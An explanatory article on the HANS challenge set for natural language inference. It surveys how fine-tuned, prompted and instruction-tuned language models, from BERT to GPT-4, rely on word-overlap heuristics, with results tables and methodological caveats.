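# How far large instruction-tuned language models rely on surface heuristics in challenge-set tests

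## The HANS test and the ways a language model can take it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers usually measure what such a model can do by its accuracy on a set of questions. This score can mislead because a surface feature of the questions, called a cue, may happen to correlate with the right answer. A model that answers from the cue will score well without doing the reasoning that the questions were meant to test. To guard against this, researchers build challenge sets, in which a suspected shortcut, or heuristic, gives the wrong answer on a known share of the items.

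HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set of 30,000 pairs of English sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to show that language models of the time judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by checking whether the two shared words. Those models were far smaller than later ones, and researchers trained them specifically for the task. Later models mostly answer from a written prompt, so whether they still rely on shared words depends partly on how researchers give them the test.

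### The task and the three heuristics

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Take the premise "Maria sold her old bicycle to the man next door." The hypothesis "A neighbour bought a bicycle" follows from it, although the two share only the word "bicycle". "The man next door sold her old bicycle to Maria" does not follow, although every word of it occurs in the premise. In ordinary text, hypotheses that share many words with the premise often do follow from it, so a model may come to rely on shared words as a cue.

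HANS targets three overlap heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a model answers "entailment" (the hypothesis must be true) whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in whatever order. The subsequence heuristic applies when the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise. The constituent heuristic applies when that stretch is also a complete phrase or clause. Each of them is often right:

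| Heuristic | Item where it works | Item where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

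The three heuristics are nested. "The actor slept" is a complete clause of its premise, so it is also a continuous stretch of the premise, and all its words occur there. All three heuristics therefore predict "entailment". "The lawyer danced" triggers only the subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics. Its words stand side by side in the premise, but "the lawyer" is the object of "near", and the senator danced. "The lawyer visited the doctors" triggers only lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues classified every item under the narrowest heuristic that fits it, which lets a tester see at which level a model goes wrong.

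### How HANS works

The sentences come from templates. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has ten templates, or subcases, which cover grammatical constructions such as passives, relative clauses and conditionals. The heuristic gives the right answer in five of the ten and the wrong answer in the rest. HANS has 1,000 items from each of the 30 subcases, so exactly half of its items are entailment.

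The word lists deliberately use ordinary words, such as "lawyer", "actor" and "senator" for people and "see", "help" and "advise" for actions. Almost any of these people could do any of these things to any other, so a model cannot rely on plausibility, as it could to reject "The book read the student" without analysing the grammar. Where an item depends on which sentence patterns a verb allows, McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant patterns in the models' training data, so unfamiliarity with the verb is unlikely to explain a wrong answer.

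Most NLI datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction (the hypothesis must be false) and neutral (it could be true or false). HANS has two, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral is often blurry in its items. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but a reader would take it to suggest that the actor did not. Testers count both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers from a three-label model as non-entailment.

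### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, then tested them on HANS. Three were older designs: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; and SPINN, which receives a grammatical parse of each sentence. The fourth was BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, which had first learned from a large body of general text by filling in masked words. In the table below, the HANS columns show the average of the scores for the three heuristics.

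| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | HANS, entailment items | HANS, non-entailment items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |

Random guessing would score 50% on both the entailment and non-entailment items in HANS. These models answered almost exactly as if they were following the overlap heuristics, and BERT, the most accurate of them on MNLI, was only slightly less extreme than the rest. BERT's few correct answers on non-entailment items were concentrated in certain constructions. It got 39% of the items with conjoined nouns right ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists"), about half of those with a clause under "if" or "unless", and none of those that swapped the subject and object.

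Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions. The same population averaged 92% on MNLI, and three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both kinds of item, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment. Some of the sentences are tricky to parse, which lowers human accuracy on both kinds but does not produce a gap like 97% on entailment and 12% on non-entailment.

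### Why MNLI taught the heuristic

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which takes its premises from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. A crowdworker read each premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The training portion has 392,702 pairs. Nobody asked the workers to write misleading sentences, and they had little reason to. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suspect, in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed a true sentence.

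McCoy and colleagues found far more training pairs that support each heuristic than contradict it: 2,158 against 261 for lexical overlap, 1,274 against 72 for subsequence, and 1,004 against 58 for constituent. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model can get those right with a second shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation. If it got the remaining 128 wrong, it would lose only about 0.03 percentage points of training accuracy, so training puts very little pressure on it to learn the exception.

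Low word overlap can also bias a model, towards non-entailment, though this is less well known. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) sorted pairs from SNLI, an older corpus of the same kind, by how many words premise and hypothesis share. At full overlap, the only level HANS tests, BERT was nearly perfect on entailment and poor on non-entailment, as it was on HANS. The bias was hardly noticeable just below full overlap. It reversed when premise and hypothesis shared less than a fifth of their words, where BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailment pairs right and only 55.5% of the entailment pairs.

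One could still blame the model rather than the data. Perhaps BERT could not tell a subject from an object in the first place. The 2020 experiment by Min and colleagues was a direct test of that. They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, labelled the resulting pairs as non-entailment and added them to the training set. If BERT lacked the grammar, a few examples of one construction should have done little for the others. In fact 405 added examples were enough for a perfect score on the subject–object swaps in HANS. With 1,215, accuracy on all the non-entailment items for lexical overlap rose from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on MNLI did not move. (The starting point is higher than in the 2019 paper because it averages 100 separately fine-tuned copies of BERT, which, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, reported, ranged from 5% to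 55% on these items.)

Accuracy rose even on constructions absent from the added examples, such as sentences with prepositional phrases, where it went from 41% to 89%. The exception was passives, which BERT got right only 13% of the time even with all 1,215 added examples. So for much of HANS, BERT seems to have already had the grammatical knowledge but not to have learned from MNLI to apply it to inference. It may have lacked the knowledge needed for passives.

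More recent work by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), *UNMASK*, also recovered word overlap, among other patterns, for BERT trained on MNLI, without specifying it in advance. They had a language model propose surface patterns from unlabelled examples, edited each pattern out of sentence pairs while keeping the relation between the sentences, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

### Three ways to give a model the test

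In 2019, researchers normally fine-tuned a model before testing it. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of the task, here MNLI, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fine-tuned model scores each of the three labels, and the label with the highest score is its answer.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) popularized a second way of giving a model a test, using GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The tester puts solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the item to be answered. GPT-3's prompt had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations in most tasks. The method is called in-context learning because the model's weights don't change, and whatever it learns about the task comes from the prompt alone. It works with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

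The third way is to state the task in plain words and give no demonstrations. Base models tend to be bad at this. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used instruction tuning to improve performance. They trained a 137-billion-parameter base model further on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and it became better at kinds of task not included in that training. Chat models build on this idea, often with training on human preferences as well.

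The meaning of a low score on the non-entailment items depends on how the model takes the test. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it shows what the model learned from several hundred thousand pairs in which word overlap nearly always goes with entailment. With demonstrations, the prompt contains at most a few dozen pairs. With an instruction alone, it contains none, so a preference for overlap must come from earlier training. Brown and colleagues counted this as an advantage of testing without examples, which avoids spurious correlations unless they are very widespread in the pretraining text.

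An instruction-tuned model given no examples in its prompt has still trained on labelled inference pairs if its developer left NLI datasets in the tuning mixture. Wei and colleagues removed every NLI dataset, and the paraphrase datasets too, from the mixture before testing their model on NLI.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports HANS results for all three methods. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI reached 52%, while GPT-4o reached 82% both with five demonstrations and with none. Because both the model and the method differ, this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the newer generation of models. Larger models can also be fine-tuned, and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B on part of MNLI. Its answers still leaned strongly towards "entailment"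 afterwards.

### How a prompted model gives an answer

A base model has no output marked "entailment". It has a probability for every possible next word, so the tester picks a label word for each label, such as "True" for entailment and "False" for non-entailment, and compares their probabilities. In the format that Brown and colleagues used for one inference test, the prompt contains the premise, then the hypothesis, then "True or False?" and "answer:". The rule is

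answer = the label word *w* with the highest P(*w* | prompt),

where P(*w* | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to *w* as the continuation of the prompt.

The rule ignores any probability the model gives to words outside the chosen list. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.20 and "No" 0.25. The two negative answers total 0.45, but the rule returns "True" because "No" was not on the list. Wei and colleagues pointed out this weakness and added the permitted answers to the end of the prompt, so that the model would concentrate its probability on them. Another method is to read the model's written reply, as Min, Yang and Wein did with GPT-4o, which they told to respond with "Yes" or "No".

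### Two numbers for every result

A single accuracy figure hides most of what HANS can reveal. Let *E* be a model's accuracy on the entailment items and *N* its accuracy on the non-entailment items; these are its per-class accuracies. Then

balanced accuracy = (*E* + *N*) / 2

share of "entailment" answers = (*E* + 1 − *N*) / 2

A model correctly labels a fraction *E* of the entailment items "entailment" and wrongly gives that label to a fraction 1 − *N* of the non-entailment items. Each class is half of HANS, so the share of all items labeled "entailment" is the average of these two fractions, which gives the second formula. The equal split also makes balanced accuracy the same as ordinary accuracy.

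Suppose a hypothetical model A gets all the entailment items and 40% of the non-entailment items right, while model B gets 40% of the entailment items and all the non-entailment items right. Both have a balanced accuracy of 70%, but A answers "entailment" 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The overlap heuristics predict all of A's errors and none of B's. By the same formulas, BERT in 2019 had a balanced accuracy of about 55% and an "entailment" share of about 93%, compared with 76% and 49% for the crowdworkers.

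They can also be solved for *E* and *N*, which helps when a paper reports accuracy without splitting it by class. *E* is the accuracy plus the "entailment" share minus one half, and *N* is the accuracy minus that share plus one half. The fine-tuned BERT models in the 2025 comparison had an accuracy of 52% and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. *E* is therefore roughly 97% and *N* roughly 7%, so these models, too, almost always followed the heuristics.

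A high share of "entailment" answers could come from word overlap or from answer bias, a general tendency to give one answer. Every HANS item, in both classes, has full overlap, so a model that responds to overlap and a model that defaults to "True" whatever the item says will produce the same scores. BERT's MNLI result rules out answer bias as the explanation, because the three labels are about equally common there and a model that always answered "entailment" could not have reached 84%. A prompted model needs a similar check, on pairs that share few words, before anyone can attribute its errors to overlap.

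## What model size and pretraining change

The BERT model behind the 2019 results had 110 million parameters (weights) and was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text. Later models have up to several thousand times as many parameters and were pretrained on far more text, and either change might weaken the overlap heuristics. The cleanest test is to fine-tune several models on the same MNLI pairs, so that little except the model differs. Researchers can test much larger models by prompting them instead, but the scores then also depend on the prompt.

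### The same model trained 100 times

A comparison between two models means little if either would score quite differently after a second round of training. For HANS this is a real worry. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, always from the same pretrained weights and on the same examples. They varied only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label. On MNLI the copies were nearly interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the items on average. The spread from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS came from four of the five constructions:

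| Construction | Non-entailment item | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
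| Subject–object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on non-entailment items varied less between copies for the other two heuristics, ranging from 1% to 14% for subsequence and from 3% to 24% for constituent. McCoy and colleagues suspect that many weight settings fit MNLI about equally well, so chance during training determines which one a copy ends up with. Some of those settings take account of word order when all the words match and others mostly ignore it, but a tester can't tell from MNLI accuracy which kind a copy has.

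One run per model is therefore too few, and three may be too few as well. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT three times in 2026, and it averaged 9.5% on the same kind of item, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared the base and large versions of BERT with those of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. They fine-tuned every model six times and reported the median. They tested each model after one pass through MNLI and again after six passes. Their HANS-Overlap test is the lexical overlap part of HANS.

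| Model | Passes | MNLI | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
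| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

Model size, pretraining and longer fine-tuning all improved accuracy on the non-entailment items but barely changed MNLI accuracy. After one pass of fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored 2 points higher than RoBERTa-base on MNLI and 72 points higher on the non-entailment items. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is less controlled than the comparison between sizes, because RoBERTa differs from BERT in its pretraining procedure as well as in the amount of text.

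BERT-base's improvement with longer training is mostly an illusion. Bandel and colleagues summarize each model by *E* − *N*, its accuracy on entailment items minus its accuracy on non-entailment items. For BERT-base this gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5. *E* − *N* equals twice the share of "entailment" answers, minus one, so it measures how lopsided the answers are rather than how many are right. BERT-base gained 40 points on non-entailment items and lost 35 on entailment items, so it stopped answering "entailment" by default without learning to tell the classes apart. RoBERTa's improvement is real, since its accuracy on entailment items stayed at 98% or more.

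The same experiment covered two other tasks in which shared words mislead. PAWS tests paraphrase detection with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Larger models always recognized more of the non-paraphrases, but even the best, ELECTRA-large, got only 42% of them right after six passes, compared with 94% of the true paraphrases. ALSQA, a set of 365 questions that Bandel and colleagues built, tests whether a model can tell if a passage answers a question that shares most of its content words with the passage. After one pass, ELECTRA-base correctly rejected 54% of the unanswerable questions and ELECTRA-large 71%. Five more passes added only about one point to each, whereas size helped in all three tasks.

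RoBERTa-large had nearly solved the lexical overlap part of HANS, but no model scored above 56.6% on PAWS as a whole. The exceptions in HANS may be easier to learn. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models directly on examples from each test. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and people checked them individually, whereas HANS sentences come from a few dozen templates.

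Tu and colleagues found the same order of models on the whole of HANS, with smaller gaps. BERT-base scored 62.5%, BERT-large 71.4%, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. They trained the models for up to 20 passes through MNLI. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. In 2025, Min and colleagues used the usual three passes so that their BERT results would be comparable with earlier ones, though they note that going beyond ten improves HANS scores significantly. Their 52% for BERT, like the 2019 figure, is therefore partly a result of stopping early.

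### Rare counterexamples

Few examples in MNLI contradict the heuristic, but Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models generalize from those few exceptions. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. To test the idea, they ranked all the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and deleted them from the top down. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than a BERT with random starting weights. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did no harm. This also explains why longer training helps, since the model's error on the exceptions took more than 15 passes to approach zero, much longer than its error on MNLI as a whole. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models come out of pretraining better prepared for rare cases. They sorted 3,000 sentences by the probability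 a group of language models assigned them, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The large versions beat the base versions by 4% to 8% on probable sentences and by 15% to 33% on improbable ones.

### Llama and Qwen models after fine-tuning

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used Llama 2 7B, which is about 60 times the size of BERT-base. They fine-tuned copies of it on different amounts of MNLI, from none to almost the whole training set, and then trained them further on pairs that another copy had written. In one version of this second stage, they chose the pairs so that every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS fell towards zero. A model of this size still learns to treat overlap as a sign of entailment if nothing in its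 training data contradicts it.

With an unfiltered sample of the model-written pairs, the damage was milder and inconsistent. Zhang and Pavlick had expected accuracy on HANS to fall while accuracy on MNLI rose, but they saw this clearly only in the copies that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. The reason may be that the model-written pairs were only slightly more skewed than MNLI. Among pairs with full overlap, entailment outnumbered non-entailment by about 11 to 1 in the 1.8 million model-written pairs and by about 9 to 1 in MNLI.

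Language models are also a poor source of the missing counterexamples. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an attempt to weaken shortcuts in BERT by having a language model rewrite MNLI pairs. One instruction raised word overlap considerably, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailment pairs with full overlap. A method that was given the heuristic in advance did far better, reaching 69.8% on HANS. It trains BERT alongside a simple model that sees only overlap features, so that BERT gains little from learning what those features already predict.

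Gao and colleagues published results for two newer models in September 2026:

| Model, plain fine-tuning | MNLI, two labels | HANS, entailment items | HANS, non-entailment items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

Both models answered "entailment" on nearly 80% of HANS. Adding a written warning against the overlap heuristics to every training example changed little, as Llama rose to 42.3% on the non-entailment items and Qwen fell to 43.4%. Gao and colleagues propose training the model to give the right answer more readily after the warning and less readily after advice to follow the heuristics. This brought Llama to 47.5% and Qwen to 50.3%.

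Gao and colleagues were studying what happens when training data are scarce, and they used 1,000 MNLI pairs, so these scores are weak evidence that size has done almost nothing since 2019. At the rate that Tu and colleagues counted, a random sample of that size contains about two non-entailment pairs with full overlap and only five or six entailment pairs with full overlap, so the models had little direct evidence against the heuristic or for it. They may have extended a pattern from pairs with partial overlap or acquired the preference in pretraining, and these scores don't show which.

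Other evidence suggests that the amount of training data matters a good deal. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the answers of a larger "teacher". With standard distillation, students from the Qwen 2.5 and DeBERTa families scored 82% on MNLI and about 52% on HANS. Kannangara and Dutta's own method adds paraphrases of each pair and gives more weight to pairs on which the teacher's answer stays the same across paraphrases. When they used this method and increased the number of MNLI pairs from 5,000 to 50,000, the Qwen student rose from 53% to 66% on HANS and the DeBERTa student from 52% to 68%, while both gained only about 4 points on MNLI. The Qwen student has 494 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so HANS scores after fine-tuning depend on more than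 model size.

### Unfamiliar constructions

A low score on the non-entailment items could also come from a gap in the training data. To make a pair with full overlap that is not entailment, the test's designers needed a word or construction that blocks the inference, such as the adverb "probably" or a passive. Pairs that depend on these are rare in MNLI, so a model could fail because it never learned how they affect the inference.

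Joshi, Pan and He (2022) raised this objection in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They also tested fine-tuned models on held-out MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI with high overlap, entailment | MNLI with high overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
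| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

The objection is part of a broader argument about what it means to rely on a cue, in which Joshi and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Word overlap has a high probability of necessity. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but the inference fails if "teacher" replaces "actor" in the hypothesis. Any competent reader therefore has to pay attention to whether the words match, but it is a mistake to treat a match as sufficient. A test for that mistake must change the label while holding the overlap fixed, which requires changing something else in the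 sentence, so the score depends partly on how well the model handles that other change.

The argument is sound, but the MNLI comparison probably makes the heuristic look weaker than it is. An 80% overlap threshold includes hypotheses with a new word, and one new word, such as "not", can determine the answer. *Looking at the Overlooked* reports that on SNLI, BERT's bias towards "entailment" was hardly noticeable just below full overlap. If that holds for MNLI, many of the pairs in the comparison would not trigger the heuristic.

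The crowdworkers made mistakes on both kinds of item, but RoBERTa-large defaulted to "entailment". It got 44% of the non-entailment items wrong and 0.1% of the entailment items.

The experiment with added subject–object swaps suggested that BERT already had much of the grammar that HANS requires, though perhaps not for passives, so not all the constructions were unfamiliar to it. RoBERTa-large's failures were probably also uneven across types of item. If it scored 92% on lexical overlap items in this run, as it did in the tests by Bandel and colleagues, it must have averaged about 38% on the other two thirds of the non-entailment items.

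When a model scores near-perfectly on entailment items but low on non-entailment items, this is good evidence that it answers "entailment" when there is full overlap, unless it detects something that blocks the inference. The scores are a poor guide to how often this causes errors outside HANS. On held-out MNLI text with high overlap, RoBERTa-large mislabelled about 6% of the non-entailment pairs.

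### A 530-billion-parameter model with demonstrations

Prompting a base model makes it possible to test it without MNLI fine-tuning. In 2022 Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the most detailed early study of HANS in this setting, using MT-NLG, their base model with 530 billion parameters. They put solved HANS items in the prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False". They normally took the solved items from different subcases than the test item, so that the model could not copy the answer from an item built on the same template.

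MT-NLG did significantly better than chance, but GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did, however many demonstrations it received. MT-NLG's developers also tested versions of it saved at different points in pretraining, and those that had learned from more text were more accurate. The best had processed 270 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

For most versions, accuracy peaked at two demonstrations. With no demonstrations, the model gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 70% on average, and it was strongly biased towards one of the two answers. Two demonstrations raised the combined probability to 100% and reduced the bias. Much of the early gain therefore came from learning the format. Further demonstrations helped only the largest and longest-trained versions.

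With two demonstrations, accuracy was 70.2%. It rose to 73% when the developers used only demonstrations labelled as entailment. This is a little surprising, because such demonstrations make a model more likely to answer "entailment", and the overlap heuristics would already have produced too many of those answers. It suggests that the model had been answering "non-entailment" too often with the ordinary demonstrations. Accuracy reached 78.6% with more demonstrations and a form of calibration that shifted the threshold between the two answers to cancel the remaining answer bias. None of this changed the model's weights, so at least 8 points of its apparent weakness came from answer bias and the choice of demonstrations.

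The developers also published accuracy for each of the 30 subcases, measured with 32 demonstrations and a similar correction. The table shows the average of these scores for each heuristic, next to the mean of the 100 fine-tuned BERT copies.

| Heuristic | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | MT-NLG, entailment | MT-NLG, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96% | 28% | 64% | 98% |
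| Subsequence | 99% | 5% | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 99% | 13% | 76% | 70% |

Overall, MT-NLG got about 75% of the entailment items and 76% of the non-entailment items right. The similarity of these two figures means little, because the correction pushes the model towards giving each answer equally often. The differences between types of overlap are more informative. When the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, the model nearly always rejected false inferences but also missed many true ones. When the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise, the model accepted more inferences of both kinds. A difference in difficulty alone would not raise accuracy on entailment items while lowering it on non-entailment items. MT-NLG still responded to surface similarity, but a verbatim stretch of text swayed it more than shared vocabulary did.

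Some individual results bear on the objection about unfamiliar constructions. MT-NLG could tell non-entailed passives from entailed ones, getting 95% of the former and 75% of the latter right. The fine-tuned BERT copies averaged 1% on the non-entailed ones. Larger-scale pretraining may well have supplied grammar that BERT lacked, though the demonstrations could have helped. MT-NLG was worst, at 26%, on items like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail "The managers heard the secretary". People often misread those too. It also accepted only 46% of inferences like the one from "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" to "The secretaries saw the actors", an error less typical of people. BERT got 83% of those right, but it labeled almost everything "entailment".

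Accuracy also depended on the choice of demonstrations. When the developers stopped excluding demonstrations from the test item's own subcase, accuracy rose substantially as they added more. With the exclusion in place, adding demonstrations generally lowered accuracy, except for the largest and longest-trained versions. Learning from a prompt resembled fine-tuning on MNLI in that the model did best on the kinds of example it had just seen. The developers concluded that in-context learning does not automatically avoid the problem of narrow training data.

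### Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models

Base models had improved a good deal by the time *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on HANS and four other inference benchmarks. The six were Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three models from the Mistral family. The prompt listed "A. Entailment" and "B. Non-Entailment", and the model's answer was the more probable letter.

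Without demonstrations, all six models did rather poorly on HANS. One demonstration improved the results significantly, three or four gave most of the gain, and scores stopped rising after about ten. Within each family, larger models did better. In the Llama family, this difference can be attributed fairly cleanly to size, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text.

MT-NLG had usually performed best with two demonstrations, and how the demonstrations were chosen may explain part of the difference. Madaan and colleagues picked theirs at random, without excluding examples from the test item's subcase. Ten random examples would cover eight or nine of the 30 subcases on average, so the prompt would contain a solved example of the same construction for more than a quarter of the test items.

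The weak results without demonstrations are also hard to attribute to word overlap, because "entailment" was always option A. A model that tended to choose A would make the same errors as one that relied on the heuristics.

To see when the ability develops, Madaan and colleagues trained two models of the Llama 3 design from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and tested them along the way with four demonstrations. The 70-billion-parameter model soon outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one, which never rose above chance on HANS. Since the released Llama 3.1 8B does better, they infer that a model of this size improves only late in pretraining. MT-NLG had reached about 70% after only 270 billion tokens, which suggests that size can partly make up for less training. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

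Accuracy on HANS rose unevenly during training, even in the larger model. Madaan and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how steadily each score rose. It is 1 if every saved version of a model scores higher than the one before and around 0 if there is no trend. For HANS accuracy, it was 0.57 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.32 for the smaller one, so a version could easily score lower than one saved shortly before it.

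The largest model's mistakes on ordinary inference items no longer look much like the result of a heuristic. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found all of them open to interpretation. One item pairs the premise "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" with the hypothesis "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". The hypothesis reuses most of the premise's words, and the model answered "entailment". MNLI's label is "neutral", but 66 of 100 human annotators also chose "entailment". The same pair is one of 526 that all 100 BERT copies trained by McCoy and colleagues got wrong.

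HANS had been public for five years by then, so the models might have seen its items during pretraining. Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of their own two models for eight-token sequences that also occur in the benchmark. They found few or no contaminated HANS items, and removing such items left the scores essentially unchanged. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain those two models' scores, but the search did not cover the training data of the six released models. It would also miss text that uses the HANS templates with different nouns and verbs, and a model could learn the constructions from such text without seeing any test items.

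## How instruction-tuned models score on HANS

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed HANS scores for instruction-tuned models, with accuracy for each heuristic and each class.

### Eight chat models

Yuan and colleagues took 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic, split equally across classes and templates, and 3,000 MNLI pairs for comparison. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini-Pro, and five smaller models with downloadable weights, using four prompts for each model. The first prompt gave only the instruction, and the second added three random MNLI pairs as demonstrations. The other two used chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, one without demonstrations and one with them.

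Here are five of the models under the plainest prompt. Each cell gives accuracy on entailment items, then on non-entailment items.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |
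| ChatGLM3 6B | 75.4% / 41.7% | 82.4% / 25.5% | 79.4% / 14.6% |

Averaged over the three heuristics, GPT-4 got 96% of the entailment items and about 85% of the non-entailment items right, compared with 75% and 77% for the 2019 crowdworkers. GPT-4 made no mistakes on non-entailment items that rearrange the premise's words, the kind BERT is best known for failing. Most of its errors were on hypotheses that appear word for word in the premise, where it accepted false inferences much more often than it rejected true ones. MT-NLG, the 530-billion-parameter base model, had the same weakness two years earlier. Every model in the table did better on hypotheses that rearrange the premise's words than on hypotheses copied word for word from the premise.

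Many people would accept some of these mistaken inferences too. For example, Yuan and colleagues print a response in which the model infers "The judge knew the lawyer" from "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor". The inference is strictly invalid, and HANS counts it as an error. A fifth of the non-entailment subsequence items have this construction.

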